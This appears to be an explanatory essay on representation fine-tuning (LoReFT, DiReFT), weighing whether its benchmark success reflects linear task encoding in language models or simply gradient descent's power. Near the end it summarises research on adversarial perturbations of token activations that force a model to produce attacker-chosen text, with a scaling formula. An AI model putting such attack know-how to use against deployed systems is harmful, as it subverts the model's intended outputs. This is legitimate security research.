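# What the success of representation fine-tuning reveals about how language models encode tasks

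## How representation fine-tuning works and what it achieved

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) is a family of methods that adapt a trained language model to a new task by training small edits to the vectors the model produces as it processes a prompt. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, stay unchanged. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the family and its main member, low-rank linear subspace ReFT (LoReFT), in *ReFT* (2024). On several benchmarks, LoReFT beat the standard parameter-efficient fine-tuning method while training 15 to 65 times fewer parameters.

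LoReFT grew out of interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Its success may therefore be evidence about how language models work internally, but that evidence can be interpreted in several ways. Models may hold the information that a task needs in simple linear subspaces, which LoReFT finds. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, may be able to achieve a lot by adjusting a few thousand parameters placed almost anywhere in a model. Or the edit may teach the model very little and instead select an ability it already had.

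### Hidden states, subspaces and cheap fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. Each layer adds two outputs to the hidden state it receives. The attention output brings in information from other positions, while the layer computes the feed-forward output at that position alone. The running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers take this sum as input, so an edit at layer 10 can alter everything that the layers above it compute.

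A hidden state with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A subspace is a set of directions within that space, and its rank is the number of independent directions in it. Much of the original evidence comes from LLaMA-7B, a model Meta released in 2023. It has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a rank-8 subspace covers eight of 4,096 independent directions.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) adapts a model by training a small number of parameters while the rest stay frozen. The best-known method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where the model multiplies a vector by a weight matrix, LoRA adds a second path in which one trained matrix, A, reduces the vector to r numbers (r is the rank) and another, B, expands them again. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 LoRA update for it has 65,536. Over a whole model, as *Learning to Reason in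 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) points out, LoRA reduces the number of trained parameters from billions to millions. LoRA normally acts at every token, including those the model generates, and a user can merge the update into the weights after training so that it adds no computation at run time.

### Three questions about encoding

Asking how a model encodes a task combines three questions: whether the relevant information is present in the hidden states, whether the model uses it to produce its output, and what format it takes, such as a position along one direction or a more complicated pattern.

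To test whether hidden states contain a property, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts the property from those states. If a probe can recover a sentence's sentiment from layer 12, the information is present there, but later layers might not use it. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes as expected.

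Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, did both for numbers. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the value of a number from the hidden state, then pushed the state along the regression's direction while the model added four-digit numbers. They counted an error when a positive push made the sum larger, for instance 5560 instead of 5555 for 1234 + 4321. Stronger pushes produced more errors, and past a certain strength there were over five per thousand problems. So the value is present, and the model responds to the direction in which the probe found it. The format is less certain. A straight-line fit worked, but the model could also hold the number in a second form which no linear probe would pick up. (The general claim that models encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces is the linear representation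 hypothesis.)

### From interchange interventions to LoReFT

LoReFT descends directly from the interchange intervention, which tests whether a model uses information stored in its hidden states. An experimenter runs the model on one input, the base, but replaces part of a hidden state with the value it takes on a different input, the source. For example, the base might begin "The key to the cabinets" and the source "The keys to the cabinets". The experimenter might hypothesize that some part of the hidden state stores whether the subject is singular or plural, and that the model uses that part to choose between "is" and "are". If so, replacing that part with its value from the source should make the model continue the base sentence with "are".

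The hard bit is knowing which part to swap, since a concept may lie across many entries of the vector at once. The distributed interchange intervention therefore swaps a subspace:

b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Here b is the base state and s is the source state. R is a matrix with r rows and d columns whose rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. Multiplying a state by R gives its r coordinates within the subspace. The bracketed term is the source's coordinates minus the base's, and Rᵀ converts that difference into a d-dimensional vector that can be added to b. Because RRᵀ is the identity matrix, multiplying the edited state by R gives Rb + Rs − Rb, which equals Rs. The edited state therefore has the source's coordinates within the subspace and matches the base state in all directions perpendicular to it.

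Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2023, is a way of learning R. The experimenter first writes down a hypothesised causal model, a simple account of which variables determine the output. For every pair of base and source inputs, the causal model predicts the answer after a swap, such as "are" for the pair above. In training, the language model runs on both inputs of many such pairs, with the current R determining what gets swapped. Gradient descent adjusts R to raise the probability of the predicted answer, while the language model stays frozen. If swapping the learned subspace also produces the predicted answers on new pairs, that supports the hypothesis that the language model holds the variable there and uses it.

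DAS is already a fairly powerful trained search, but it learns only where to intervene. The value it inserts is always one the model computed on a real input.

Wu and colleagues dropped that restriction. They kept the formula and put a learned function of the current state, Wh + b, in the place of the source value Rs:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

This is LoReFT, where h is the hidden state, W is a trained matrix of the same shape as R, and b is now a trained bias of r numbers instead of the base state. By the same algebra as before, the edited state's coordinates within the subspace are Wh + b, so LoReFT replaces the original coordinates. It needs no source input or causal model.

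A LoReFT edit of rank r on a hidden state of dimension d has 2rd + r trainable parameters. Rank-8 edits in all 32 layers of LLaMA-7B have about 2.1 million in total, or 0.031% of the model's parameters. This is small relative to the model but far more than the eight dimensions that each edit changes at its layer.

Wu's group also defined a stripped-down version, DiReFT:

h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

DiReFT drops LoReFT's subtraction and its requirement that the rows of R be orthonormal, which makes training faster. It has the same form as a LoRA update, but acts directly on the hidden state instead of alongside a weight matrix. DiReFT can in principle represent everything LoReFT can, by setting W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R, so where LoReFT does better at the same rank and in the same places, the difference must come from how the two methods train.

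### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, h = (2, 1, 3), and R = (0.6, 0.8, 0) defines a rank-1 subspace. The state's coordinate in the subspace is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

In the interchange, the source state s = (5, 0, 1) has coordinate 0.6 × 5 = 3. This is 1 more than the original state's coordinate, so the intervention adds one copy of R and gives (2.6, 1.8, 3), whose coordinate is also 3. The intervention does not copy the source's other properties, such as the 1 in its third place.

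For LoReFT, let W = (0, 0, 2) and let the bias be 4. Then Wh + b = 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. The existing coordinate is 2, so the edit adds 8 copies of R, which is (4.8, 6.4, 0), and gives (6.8, 7.4, 3). (DiReFT with the same numbers would add 10 instead of setting the coordinate to 10, and would end at (8, 9, 3).)

The 10 came from the third entry of h, which R ignores. LoReFT can read from anywhere in the state and write the result into the subspace, so the subspace need not be where the model stored the information. There may also be no real input that produces the value 10. If the coordinate stays between −4 and 4 on all real text, an interchange can only insert values in that range, whereas LoReFT can give the next layer a state unlike any it received in training. Even if the model responds usefully to such a state, we can't conclude from that alone what the direction does in normal operation.

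### Where the edits go and what trains them

A ReFT specification lists the function, layer and token positions for each edit. Wu and colleagues edited the first few and last few tokens of the prompt. They tuned the number of tokens at each end, the choice of layers, and whether positions within a layer share one edit. For the reasoning benchmarks, LoReFT did best with edits at all layers. For instruction-following, they settled on rank-4 edits at only four layers, applied to the first five and last five tokens of the prompt.

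These edits apply only to prompt tokens. They influence the answer indirectly, because each new token attends to the edited states. This keeps the added computation constant however long the prompt is. It also gives reason to expect weaker results on long answers, since the edited tokens become a smaller share of what the model attends to as the answer grows.

The training loss is the ordinary one for language models. For a prompt x with correct answer y₁, y₂, …, it is

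−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability under the edited model. The model sees the prompt and the correct answer so far, and gradient descent changes R, W and b to make the next correct token more likely. For classification with smaller models, the group trained a classification layer as well, and left it out of the parameter counts.

The DAS loss depends on a specific hypothesis about a variable inside the model, so it should be hard to minimize if that hypothesis is wrong. LoReFT's loss, by contrast, depends only on the probability of the right answers, so any edit that makes them more likely will reduce it.

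### The 2024 results

The original experiments used models that are now several generations old, and they matter here as history. These are the main comparisons in *ReFT*:

| Benchmark | Model | LoReFT | LoRA | Parameters trained, LoReFT | Parameters trained, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, average of 8 | LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 74.7 | 0.031% | 0.826% |
| Commonsense, average of 8 | LLaMA-13B | 83.3 | 80.5 | 0.025% | 0.670% |
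| Commonsense, average of 8 | Llama-3 8B | 86.6 | 80.8 | 0.026% | 0.700% |
| Arithmetic, average of 4 | LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 46.9 | 0.031% | 0.826% |
| Arithmetic, average of 4 | LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 51.1 | 0.025% | 0.670% |
| Alpaca-Eval win rate | Llama-2 7B | 85.60 | 81.48 | 0.0039% | 0.1245% |
| GLUE, average of 8 | RoBERTa-base | 84.2 | 84.7 | 0.015% | 0.239% |
| GLUE, average of 8 | RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 88.1 | 0.014% | 0.225% |

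The commonsense tests are multiple-choice, and the model answers without writing any reasoning first. LoReFT's lead over LoRA on LLaMA-7B is large, though about a third of it comes from a single test, HellaSwag, in which the model must pick the right ending to a passage (93.1 against 78.1). DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, came closer to LoReFT, scoring 78.1 on LLaMA-7B and 85.2 on Llama-3 8B, where it was only 1.4 points behind. The group took the rival scores from earlier papers and did not rerun them. It also trained LoReFT for more passes over the data, which could have contributed to the lead, but LoReFT still scored 79.5 on LLaMA-7B in a rerun with training matched to the rivals.

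On arithmetic, however, where the model has to write out its working, LoReFT did worse than LoRA. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it scored 26.0 on LLaMA-7B, compared with 37.5 for LoRA. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, since the researchers had chosen LoReFT's settings using held-back GSM8K training problems. They attributed it to the tasks being harder and to the edit's effect weakening as the answer gets longer.

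Answer length alone cannot explain LoReFT's weaker results on arithmetic, because Alpaca-Eval also involves long answers and LoReFT did well on it. The Alpaca-Eval score is how often GPT-4 judges the model's reply to an instruction to be better than that of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. LoReFT scored 85.60, above both full fine-tuning (80.93) and LoRA, and it still scored 81.91 when trained on only 1,000 examples, about a 64th of the data. A plausible explanation is that one wrong number often makes the rest of a calculation wrong, while a reply can keep a helpful style despite a clumsy sentence.

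The two methods performed about equally on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. LoReFT did clearly better on two of the other three kinds of task and worse on the third, and it used far fewer parameters on all four.

### LoReFT as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers soon built on LoReFT. *HEFT* (2025) lists adaptations to federated learning, where training data stays spread over many machines, and to learning several skills without interference. In *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to image models that learn a series of tasks. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which compares ways of adapting models, rates LoReFT favourably for reliability and generalisation, but it cites the 2024 experiments for these ratings and adds no new tests.

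Newer tests have been less favorable to LoReFT. Liang and colleagues used it as a baseline on mathematics with five newer models from the Llama and Qwen families. With Math10K as the training data, all five models averaged lower with LoReFT than with LoRA or no fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 84.8 with no fine-tuning, 85.2 with LoRA and 76.7 with LoReFT. The models were already good at the tests, and LoRA never raised the average by more than 0.9 points, so the experiment mostly measures how much a method harms performance. LoReFT lowered the average by 3.6 to 8.1 points. Liang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they may not have tuned LoReFT thoroughly, but their results point in the same direction as the 2024 arithmetic results.

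AxBench scores, from 0 to 2, how well a method can make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into fluent and relevant answers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists rank-4 LoReFT at 0.701 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 0.777 on the 9-billion one, far above the 0.297 and 0.322 for a direction computed by subtracting average hidden states. The paper's own method adds one trained vector at a few prompt tokens, an idea taken from ReFT, and reaches 0.758 and 0.859 with the same kind of loss. For this task, at least, LoReFT's ability to compute a different edit for each hidden state brought no visible advantage over a constant vector.

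*PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Stanford group, found that the original LoReFT did not improve steadily as its rank increased, and attributes this to a probable flaw in its initialization. R and W began as unrelated random matrices, so the edit disturbed the model from the first step, and early training was spent correcting this. Setting W equal to R and the bias to zero makes the initial edit exactly zero. With that change and a scaling factor proportional to 1/√r, higher rank improved performance. Some of the weak LoReFT scores in the literature may therefore reflect poor initialization more than any limit on what a subspace edit can do.

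The same team now calls DiReFT, which began as an ablation, the most effective form of representation fine-tuning. They also tried applying it at every token, including generated ones, as LoRA does. In supervised training of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on general instructions, rank-16 DiReFT averaged 52.72 on downstream tests, compared with 49.58 for rank-1 LoRA, which has roughly the same number of parameters. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the two scored about the same (17.50 for DiReFT and 17.70 for LoRA).

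They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers instead of training the model to imitate worked solutions. The model scored 24.79 before training. Rank-8 DiReFT raised this to 66.94 with edits at every token and 60.12 with edits on the prompt alone, while rank-1 LoRA reached 67.02. Other results in the paper vary widely. On the HumanEval coding test, all-token DiReFT scored 28.05 at rank 8 and 51.22 at rank 32, so small gaps are weak evidence. Still, the earlier deficit in arithmetic does not seem to be an unavoidable result of editing hidden states. This experiment differs from the 2024 one in model, training method, formula and edit positions, and it is not yet clear which of these closed the gap, though the lower prompt-only score suggests that position played some part.

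## The view that success shows linear, meaningful representations

One explanation of LoReFT's results is that language models already store the information a task needs, such as the sentiment of a review or whether a subject is singular or plural, along a few directions in their hidden states. Adapting the model would then take little training, because pretraining has already separated this information from everything else.

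### The argument in steps

The case for this view runs as follows:

1. Intervention experiments have located many concepts in linear subspaces of hidden states.
2. If a task depends on concepts that models store this way, training an edit to a small subspace should adapt a model to the task cheaply.
3. LoReFT edits small subspaces, and it does adapt models cheaply.
4. So LoReFT's success supports the claim that models store task-relevant information in linear subspaces.

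Step 1 is earlier evidence, for which *ReFT* cites intervention studies on grammatical gender and number, logical and mathematical reasoning, and the attributes of entities. Step 2 is a prediction, and Wu and colleagues gave a version of it as their reason for building the method. Step 4 is the reverse inference, from the success of an edit to the form of the information.

The best argument for step 4 is that LoReFT is tightly constrained once training ends. It applies the same R, W and b to every prompt, including questions absent from the training data, and it can only write a linear function of the state (plus a constant) into a few coordinates. If the hidden states for different questions shared no structure, an edit fitted to one set of questions should be useless on another. The instruction-following result with 1,000 training examples also supports this step, since so few examples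 could hardly create the relevant distinctions from scratch.

How much step 4 adds depends on how likely LoReFT was to succeed if the claim about storage is false. Call the claim L and the success S. Then

P(L | S) / P(not L | S) = [P(S | L) / P(S | not L)] × [P(L) / P(not L)]

Suppose someone starts at even odds that language models encode tasks in linear, meaningful representations, and thinks representation fine-tuning had a 0.9 probability of succeeding if this is true. If they think it had a 0.3 probability of succeeding otherwise, its success raises the odds to 3 to 1. But if they put that second probability at 0.8, the odds rise only to about 1.1 to 1. The benchmark scores establish that the method succeeds, but they don't measure how likely success would be if the view were false, and most of the disagreement is about that probability.

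Step 2 also has a gap. A DAS experiment tests one named variable, but the commonsense benchmarks mix questions about physical objects, social situations and the reference of pronouns, and Wu and colleagues did not specify which concepts these questions depend on or which subspaces should hold them. This makes the prediction loose, because a good score confirms it but a bad one can be explained without questioning the premise about encoding. For example, when LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic, Wu and colleagues attributed this to long answers and hard problems.

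### What "linear" can mean

The linear representation hypothesis has several versions, and evidence for one need not support the others. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three:

- **Subspace:** changing a concept always moves the vector in the same direction, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".
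- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They proved links between the three for the last step of a language model, where it turns its final hidden state λ into probabilities for the next word. Each word y has a vector γ(y), and its probability is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). For two words this gives

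log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

If the differences for all male–female pairs point along one direction g, the right-hand side is α(λ · g) for some positive number α. Projecting λ onto g therefore gives the model's preference for the female word over the male one, up to scale, so the subspace version implies the measurement version here.

The direction used to read a concept from a hidden state is not generally the direction to add to change that concept. Suppose a hidden state is the two-number vector a(1, 1) + c(0, 1), where a is how strongly it represents "plural" and c is how strongly it represents "past tense". The state is then (a, a + c), so projecting it onto (1, 0) gives exactly a. But adding (1, 0) to the state raises a by 1 and also lowers c by 1. Raising a by 1 without changing c requires adding (1, 1).

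Park and colleagues convert a reading direction into a steering direction by multiplying it by the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the point more generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates of every hidden state from h to Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Steering vectors and probes are therefore different kinds of object, even though both are stored as lists of d numbers.

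Park and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 7B on 27 concepts, including verb tense, plurals and language pairs. For each concept, they averaged the differences between word pairs, leaving out one pair at a time, and checked whether the omitted pair's difference lined up with the average. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the pairs lined up much better than random pairs did. The French–Spanish direction, which they computed from word pairs alone, also separated French from Spanish passages on Wikipedia, while the male–female direction did not. When they added the male–female steering vector after the words "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

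These are good results, but they concern the final hidden state, whereas LoReFT edits earlier layers. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) warn against using the theorems to justify claims about those layers. They also note that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a network, which nobody has fully explained. The method also needs pairs of single tokens, as Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, and no pair of words differs only in whether the model is following instructions.

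A further version, which isn't among Park's three, holds that concepts combine by addition. Yao and colleagues write it as

h = b + Σᵢ xᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, xᵢ is its strength in this state and b is a constant. A model need not have a separate dimension for each feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a proof that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers have to read each feature linearly. This helps the encoding view, because it means that hidden states of 4,096 numbers could have room for the concepts behind a very large range of tasks.

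Park and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for concepts that vary independently, which would make addition convenient. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the pattern appears almost everywhere.

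One version can also be true when another is false. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a linear classifier may separate two classes even when no consistent direction leads from one to the other. In a language model, a probe might distinguish French from Spanish even though translation moves the hidden state in a different direction for each sentence.

An ablation in *ReFT* helps to show which version matters for LoReFT. If the intervention version were enough, adding a constant vector should do most of the work. Wu and colleagues tried this on the four arithmetic tests:

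| Edit | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant: h + Rᵀb | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| Set the coordinates to a constant: h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| Add a function of the state: h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| LoReFT: h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | 42.6 | 49.6 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the constant edits, which had half as many parameters and used settings chosen for LoReFT. Still, an edit that depends on the state seems to help with arithmetic. But on AxBench, a constant vector did as well as LoReFT at bringing a single concept into a reply. The subtraction in LoReFT, which comes from interchange interventions, made almost no difference.

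LoReFT can therefore succeed only if a linear function of the hidden state can determine what to write into it, and if later layers respond usefully to changes along a few directions. Its success doesn't require each concept to have its own direction, or concepts to combine by addition.

Lee and colleagues propose that any claim that a model represents something linearly should name the model, the location, the feature and the data. Their example is a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes did poorly at reading whether a piece was black or white (62–75% accuracy) but reached 99% for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent. Someone who had tried only the first pair of labels would have concluded that the model did not represent the board state linearly. A LoReFT experiment specifies a model, a set of layers and a dataset, but it specifies a task instead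 of a feature, so it does not identify what the model represents linearly.

### What Wu and colleagues concluded

Wu and colleagues claimed less than the full encoding view. They started from the hypothesis that, because earlier research had found rich semantic information in hidden states, editing those states "might be a more powerful alternative" to updating weights. This is an engineering hypothesis, which LoReFT could confirm by outperforming LoRA, whether or not the learned subspaces were meaningful.

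The clearest inference from success to encoding in "ReFT: Representation Finetuning for Language Models" concerns other people's methods. The paper says that the success of earlier work, which added steering vectors to hidden states or erased concepts from them, "affirms that representations induced by pretrained LMs carry rich semantic structure". This is the same inference as step 4. It is more convincing for methods that begin with a named concept, such as concept erasure, because the experimenter can check whether the edit changed that concept. LoReFT is trained on correct answers and never has to identify a concept.

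"ReFT: Representation Finetuning for Language Models" concludes from LoReFT's instruction-following results that a linear subspace spread across many neurons (here, single entries of the hidden state) can control the model's behavior on a vast number of tasks. The paper calls this a serious challenge to research that interprets neurons one at a time. It proposes that interpretability research should instead start by assuming that a neuron plays different roles in different contexts.

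The phrase "a linear subspace" is shorthand, since the experiment edited four layers and so used at least four subspaces. More importantly, nothing in LoReFT's training favors using few neurons, so gradient descent would probably spread R across many entries even if a handful were enough. Challenging the single-neuron approach would require showing that an edit confined to a few entries does much worse. The variants in the table above don't test this, because they all let R mix entries. The result does show that a distributed edit is sufficient for control, which is a good reason to study subspaces, but it doesn't yet justify giving up on neurons.

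The group also trained a one-dimensional edit to memorize random pairings of prompts and output tokens, and it could reliably store up to 256 of them. They took this as evidence that token identities overlap in the ordinary coordinates of the hidden state and that a learned direction can partly disentangle them. But the pairings were arbitrary, with no prior concept linking each prompt to its answer, so the result is awkward support for the idea that successful edits find meaningful structure.

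They were more cautious about the mechanism. They left the question of why ReFT works to future research, and said its power may come from creating new causal pathways.

### Combining two learned edits

The most suggestive evidence for the encoding view in *ReFT* is a small experiment on whether separately trained edits work together. If subspaces correspond to distinct abilities, a user should be able to switch on two subspaces at once and get both abilities.

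Wu and colleagues split the eight dimensions of a rank-8 LoReFT edit for LLaMA-7B into two groups of four. They trained one group to continue English text in German, using 1,000 examples from a German version of HellaSwag, and the other to follow instructions, using 1,000 examples from UltraFeedback. Each example updated only its own group's parameters. They made three passes over the data without tuning hyperparameters, and training took under ten minutes on one GPU.

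The rows of R are orthogonal, so the two groups can't overwrite each other within a layer. With both switched on, the four German coordinates take the same values as if the German edit alone were applied to the same incoming state, and likewise for the other four. This doesn't guarantee that the behaviors combine, because the later layers are nonlinear and receive both changes together.

The paper gives outputs for two prompts. Asked how to reduce air pollution, the model with only the German edit produced a German fragment meaning that the air is being made clean. With only the instruction edit, it gave a numbered list in English. With both, it listed suggestions in German, such as walking or cycling instead of driving. Asked how to kill a Linux process, the model gave one unhelpful German sentence with the German edit, an English explanation of the `kill` command with the instruction edit,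 and a German list of two methods with both. The combined answers contain mistakes in German, but they follow the format of the instruction edit and the language of the German edit.

The only evidence is these few sample outputs, with no score for how often the combination works and no comparison method. The model might have done as well with all eight dimensions trained on both datasets together, or with two edits whose directions overlapped. *ReFT* also cites earlier work that combined abilities by merging weight updates, for instance to make an instruction-tuned model less toxic. If weight updates can also be combined, combining is not a special property of subspaces in the hidden states. So the experiment adds only a little to the case for the additive version, though it is a reason to run a larger test.

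### From hypothesis to premise

Later work often treats linear encoding as the reason that editing succeeds. According to *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that read and edit hidden states, the theory of why these methods work rests on the linear representation hypothesis. A hypothesis can both explain a result and gain support from it, but citing the hypothesis as a reason to expect another editing method to work adds no evidence for it.

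The habit extends well beyond ReFT. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Among the papers they classified, more than 35 use the hypothesis to justify a linear method, while 11 offer supporting examples. They warn that citing studies of other layers and features as support can make a method seem better supported than it is.

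Brennen Hill's *HEFT*, which trains a model with LoRA and then with LoReFT, describes LoReFT as built on the "insight" that models often encode high-level concepts in linear subspaces. It later cites *ReFT* for the statement that interpretability research has shown that concepts lie in low-rank subspaces. *ReFT* does refer to such research, but its benchmark experiments didn't test whether the learned subspaces correspond to concepts.

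Hill also gives LoReFT's formula as

h + Rᵀ(W(Rh) + b − Rh)

In this version, W receives only the coordinates inside the subspace. Any edit that varied with the prompt would have to get its information from the subspace it rewrites, so we could infer much more from success about what that subspace contains. In the original formula, W takes the whole hidden state as input, so LoReFT's actual results don't support that stronger conclusion.

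## The view that success shows the power of optimisation

LoReFT's benchmark scores are weak evidence about how the model encodes tasks if almost any trainable edit would have done well. An edit can push a hidden state in any direction. The layers above transform the result non-linearly, so different pushes can lead to very different outputs, and gradient descent can adjust each trained number according to its effect on them. The tasks are also fairly easy, since a multiple-choice question only requires a model that already writes fluent English to pick from a handful of answers. With a few thousand numbers to adjust, gradient descent should find an edit that works, however the model encodes the relevant information.

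If this view is right, P(S | not L) in the previous section's odds formula is close to P(S | L), so LoReFT's success should barely change anyone's opinion about linear encoding.

Much of the best evidence for this view comes from an appendix to *ReFT*, in which Wu and colleagues tested how much text a single edit could make a model reproduce. Some of the text was random, which is a useful test because random text has no underlying concept for the edit to find.

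### Memorizing *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*

Wu and colleagues used a cut-down LoReFT edit with rank 1 and no Wh term:

h + Rᵀ(b − Rh)

They applied it at one layer, and only to the last token of the prompt. This edit has 4,097 parameters in LLaMA-7B (4,096 for R and one for b) and 5,121 in LLaMA-13B. The prompt was the meaningless string `ALIC#ID1->`, and the model had to continue it with the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The score was the share of the passage that the model reproduced before its first mistake.

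Both models reproduced 2,048 tokens perfectly with the edit at almost any layer. LLaMA-7B failed abruptly on longer passages, perhaps because of how it represents token positions or the maximum length of its pretraining texts. LLaMA-13B did better at lengths up to 2,560 tokens. When the group scrambled the order of the book's words, both models did much worse, and neither got beyond 128 tokens when the tokens were random. The group chose the training settings by educated guess, so better tuning might raise all these limits.

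For a single prompt, a rank-1 edit can replace the hidden state with any vector, so it is less restricted than it sounds. To replace the hidden state h with another state t, we can point R along t − h and set b to Rt, and the edit then gives exactly t. Low rank restricts how an edit can vary between prompts and positions, which doesn't matter when there is only one of each.

One vector can produce 2,048 different tokens in the right order without encoding them as a list, because the model's input is different at every step. Each new token attends to both the edited state and the text so far. At many steps the model would have chosen the right token anyway, so the edit only has to change its choice at the others.

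### A codebook of 256 arbitrary pairs

The second memorization test uses the random pairings mentioned in the previous section. Wu and colleagues gave each prompt the form `RAND#ID1->`, with a different ID number, and trained a single rank-1 edit to make the model answer each ID with the random token paired with it. With 256 pairs, recall was best at layer 20 of the 13B model, where it was nearly perfect.

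Here the restriction to rank 1 does matter, because all 256 prompts share the same R and b. The edit sets every prompt's hidden state to the same coordinate b along R, so it adds nothing that distinguishes the prompts and erases any differences between them along R. The information about which ID the prompt contained must come from the other directions of the hidden state, or from earlier tokens through attention. The later layers have to combine that information with b and produce a different token for each ID.

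A small example shows how they could do this. Let a = 1 for the prompt with ID 1 and a = −1 for the prompt with ID 2, and let c be the value that the edit writes, which is the same for both. Suppose a later layer computes these scores for two words:

- "apple": max(0, a + c − 1)
- "chair": max(0, −a + c − 1)

With c = 0, both words score zero for both prompts. With c = 1, "apple" scores 1 and "chair" scores 0 for the first prompt, and the scores are reversed for the second. The same constant produces two different answers because the network already distinguished the prompts and because max(0, ·) is non-linear. If everything after the edit were linear, the edit would add multiples of one fixed vector to the word scores of every prompt, so it would be poorly suited to producing 256 unrelated answers.

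Nothing in pretraining would have linked ID 17 to "chair", so gradient descent must search for a direction that happens to give the right result for all the prompts at once, as the optimisation view predicts. Layer 20, about halfway through the 13B model, may be a good place for such an edit because the last token's representation can already include the ID by then, and many layers remain to process it.

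Wu and colleagues instead took the result as evidence that R partly disentangles overlapping token identities. They reasoned that the learned scalar b, once projected back into the full state, enables the model to generate the correct token. But b is the same for all 256 prompts, so the edit moves them all to the same position along R. If that position determined the token, every prompt would give the same token.

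The appendix is inconsistent about whether the edit depends on the input. It describes the edit in the *Alice* test as input-independent because Wh has been removed, but calls b input-dependent in the codebook test, which it says uses the same edit. The most charitable reading is that "input-dependent" refers to the size of the change, b − Rh, which does depend on the prompt, although the value after the change does not.

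This experiment isn't evidence that token identities overlap, though they may well do so. A better test would train several codebooks with the same tokens but shuffled IDs. R should be similar across the codebooks if it disentangles token identities, and different if it is only a direction that happens to fit one set of pairs.

### How much information one vector can hold

*ReFT* concludes from the random-token test that a rank-1 edit can transmit over 128 bits. This is correct but far too low. Choosing one token at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 14.97 bits. If the group drew its tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of that size, then

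- 128 random tokens carry 128 × 14.97 ≈ 1,916 bits
- 256 random pairs carry 256 × 14.97 ≈ 3,831 bits

These totals are calculated from the reported results and do not appear in *ReFT*. For the 13B model, 3,831 bits is about 0.75 bits per parameter, or slightly less because recall was not quite perfect. The codebook may have held more than the random sequence because a wrong pair affects only that pair's score, while one early mistake in a sequence ruins the score for the whole sequence.

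Other researchers have found similar amounts. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, treated the question as one about security. He added a trained perturbation to the vectors of the first few tokens, just after the model had looked them up and before any layer had processed them. The goal was to make the model follow a random context with a random target sequence. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model of the open Pythia family, control over one token's vector was enough to dictate about 128 output tokens, with a 50% success rate. More generally, the longest target he could force was

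t = κfa/n

where a is the number of tokens under attack, f is the fraction of each vector's entries that the attacker may change, n is the number of contexts that one perturbation must handle at once, and κ is a constant for each model.

Fort chose the entries at random when f was below 1, and only their number seemed to matter. This doesn't settle whether random directions are also good enough for real tasks. The n in the formula corresponds to the codebook test, where one perturbation could serve up to eight contexts, each with its own target, but the targets had to be proportionally shorter. We would expect this if the vector can carry only a fixed amount of information.

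Across five Pythia models, Fort needed between 15 and 24 vector entries per output token. The random-token result in *ReFT* is 4,096/128 = 32 entries per token, which is a little less efficient than the Pythia results but more efficient than the 48 Fort found for Microsoft's Phi-1.

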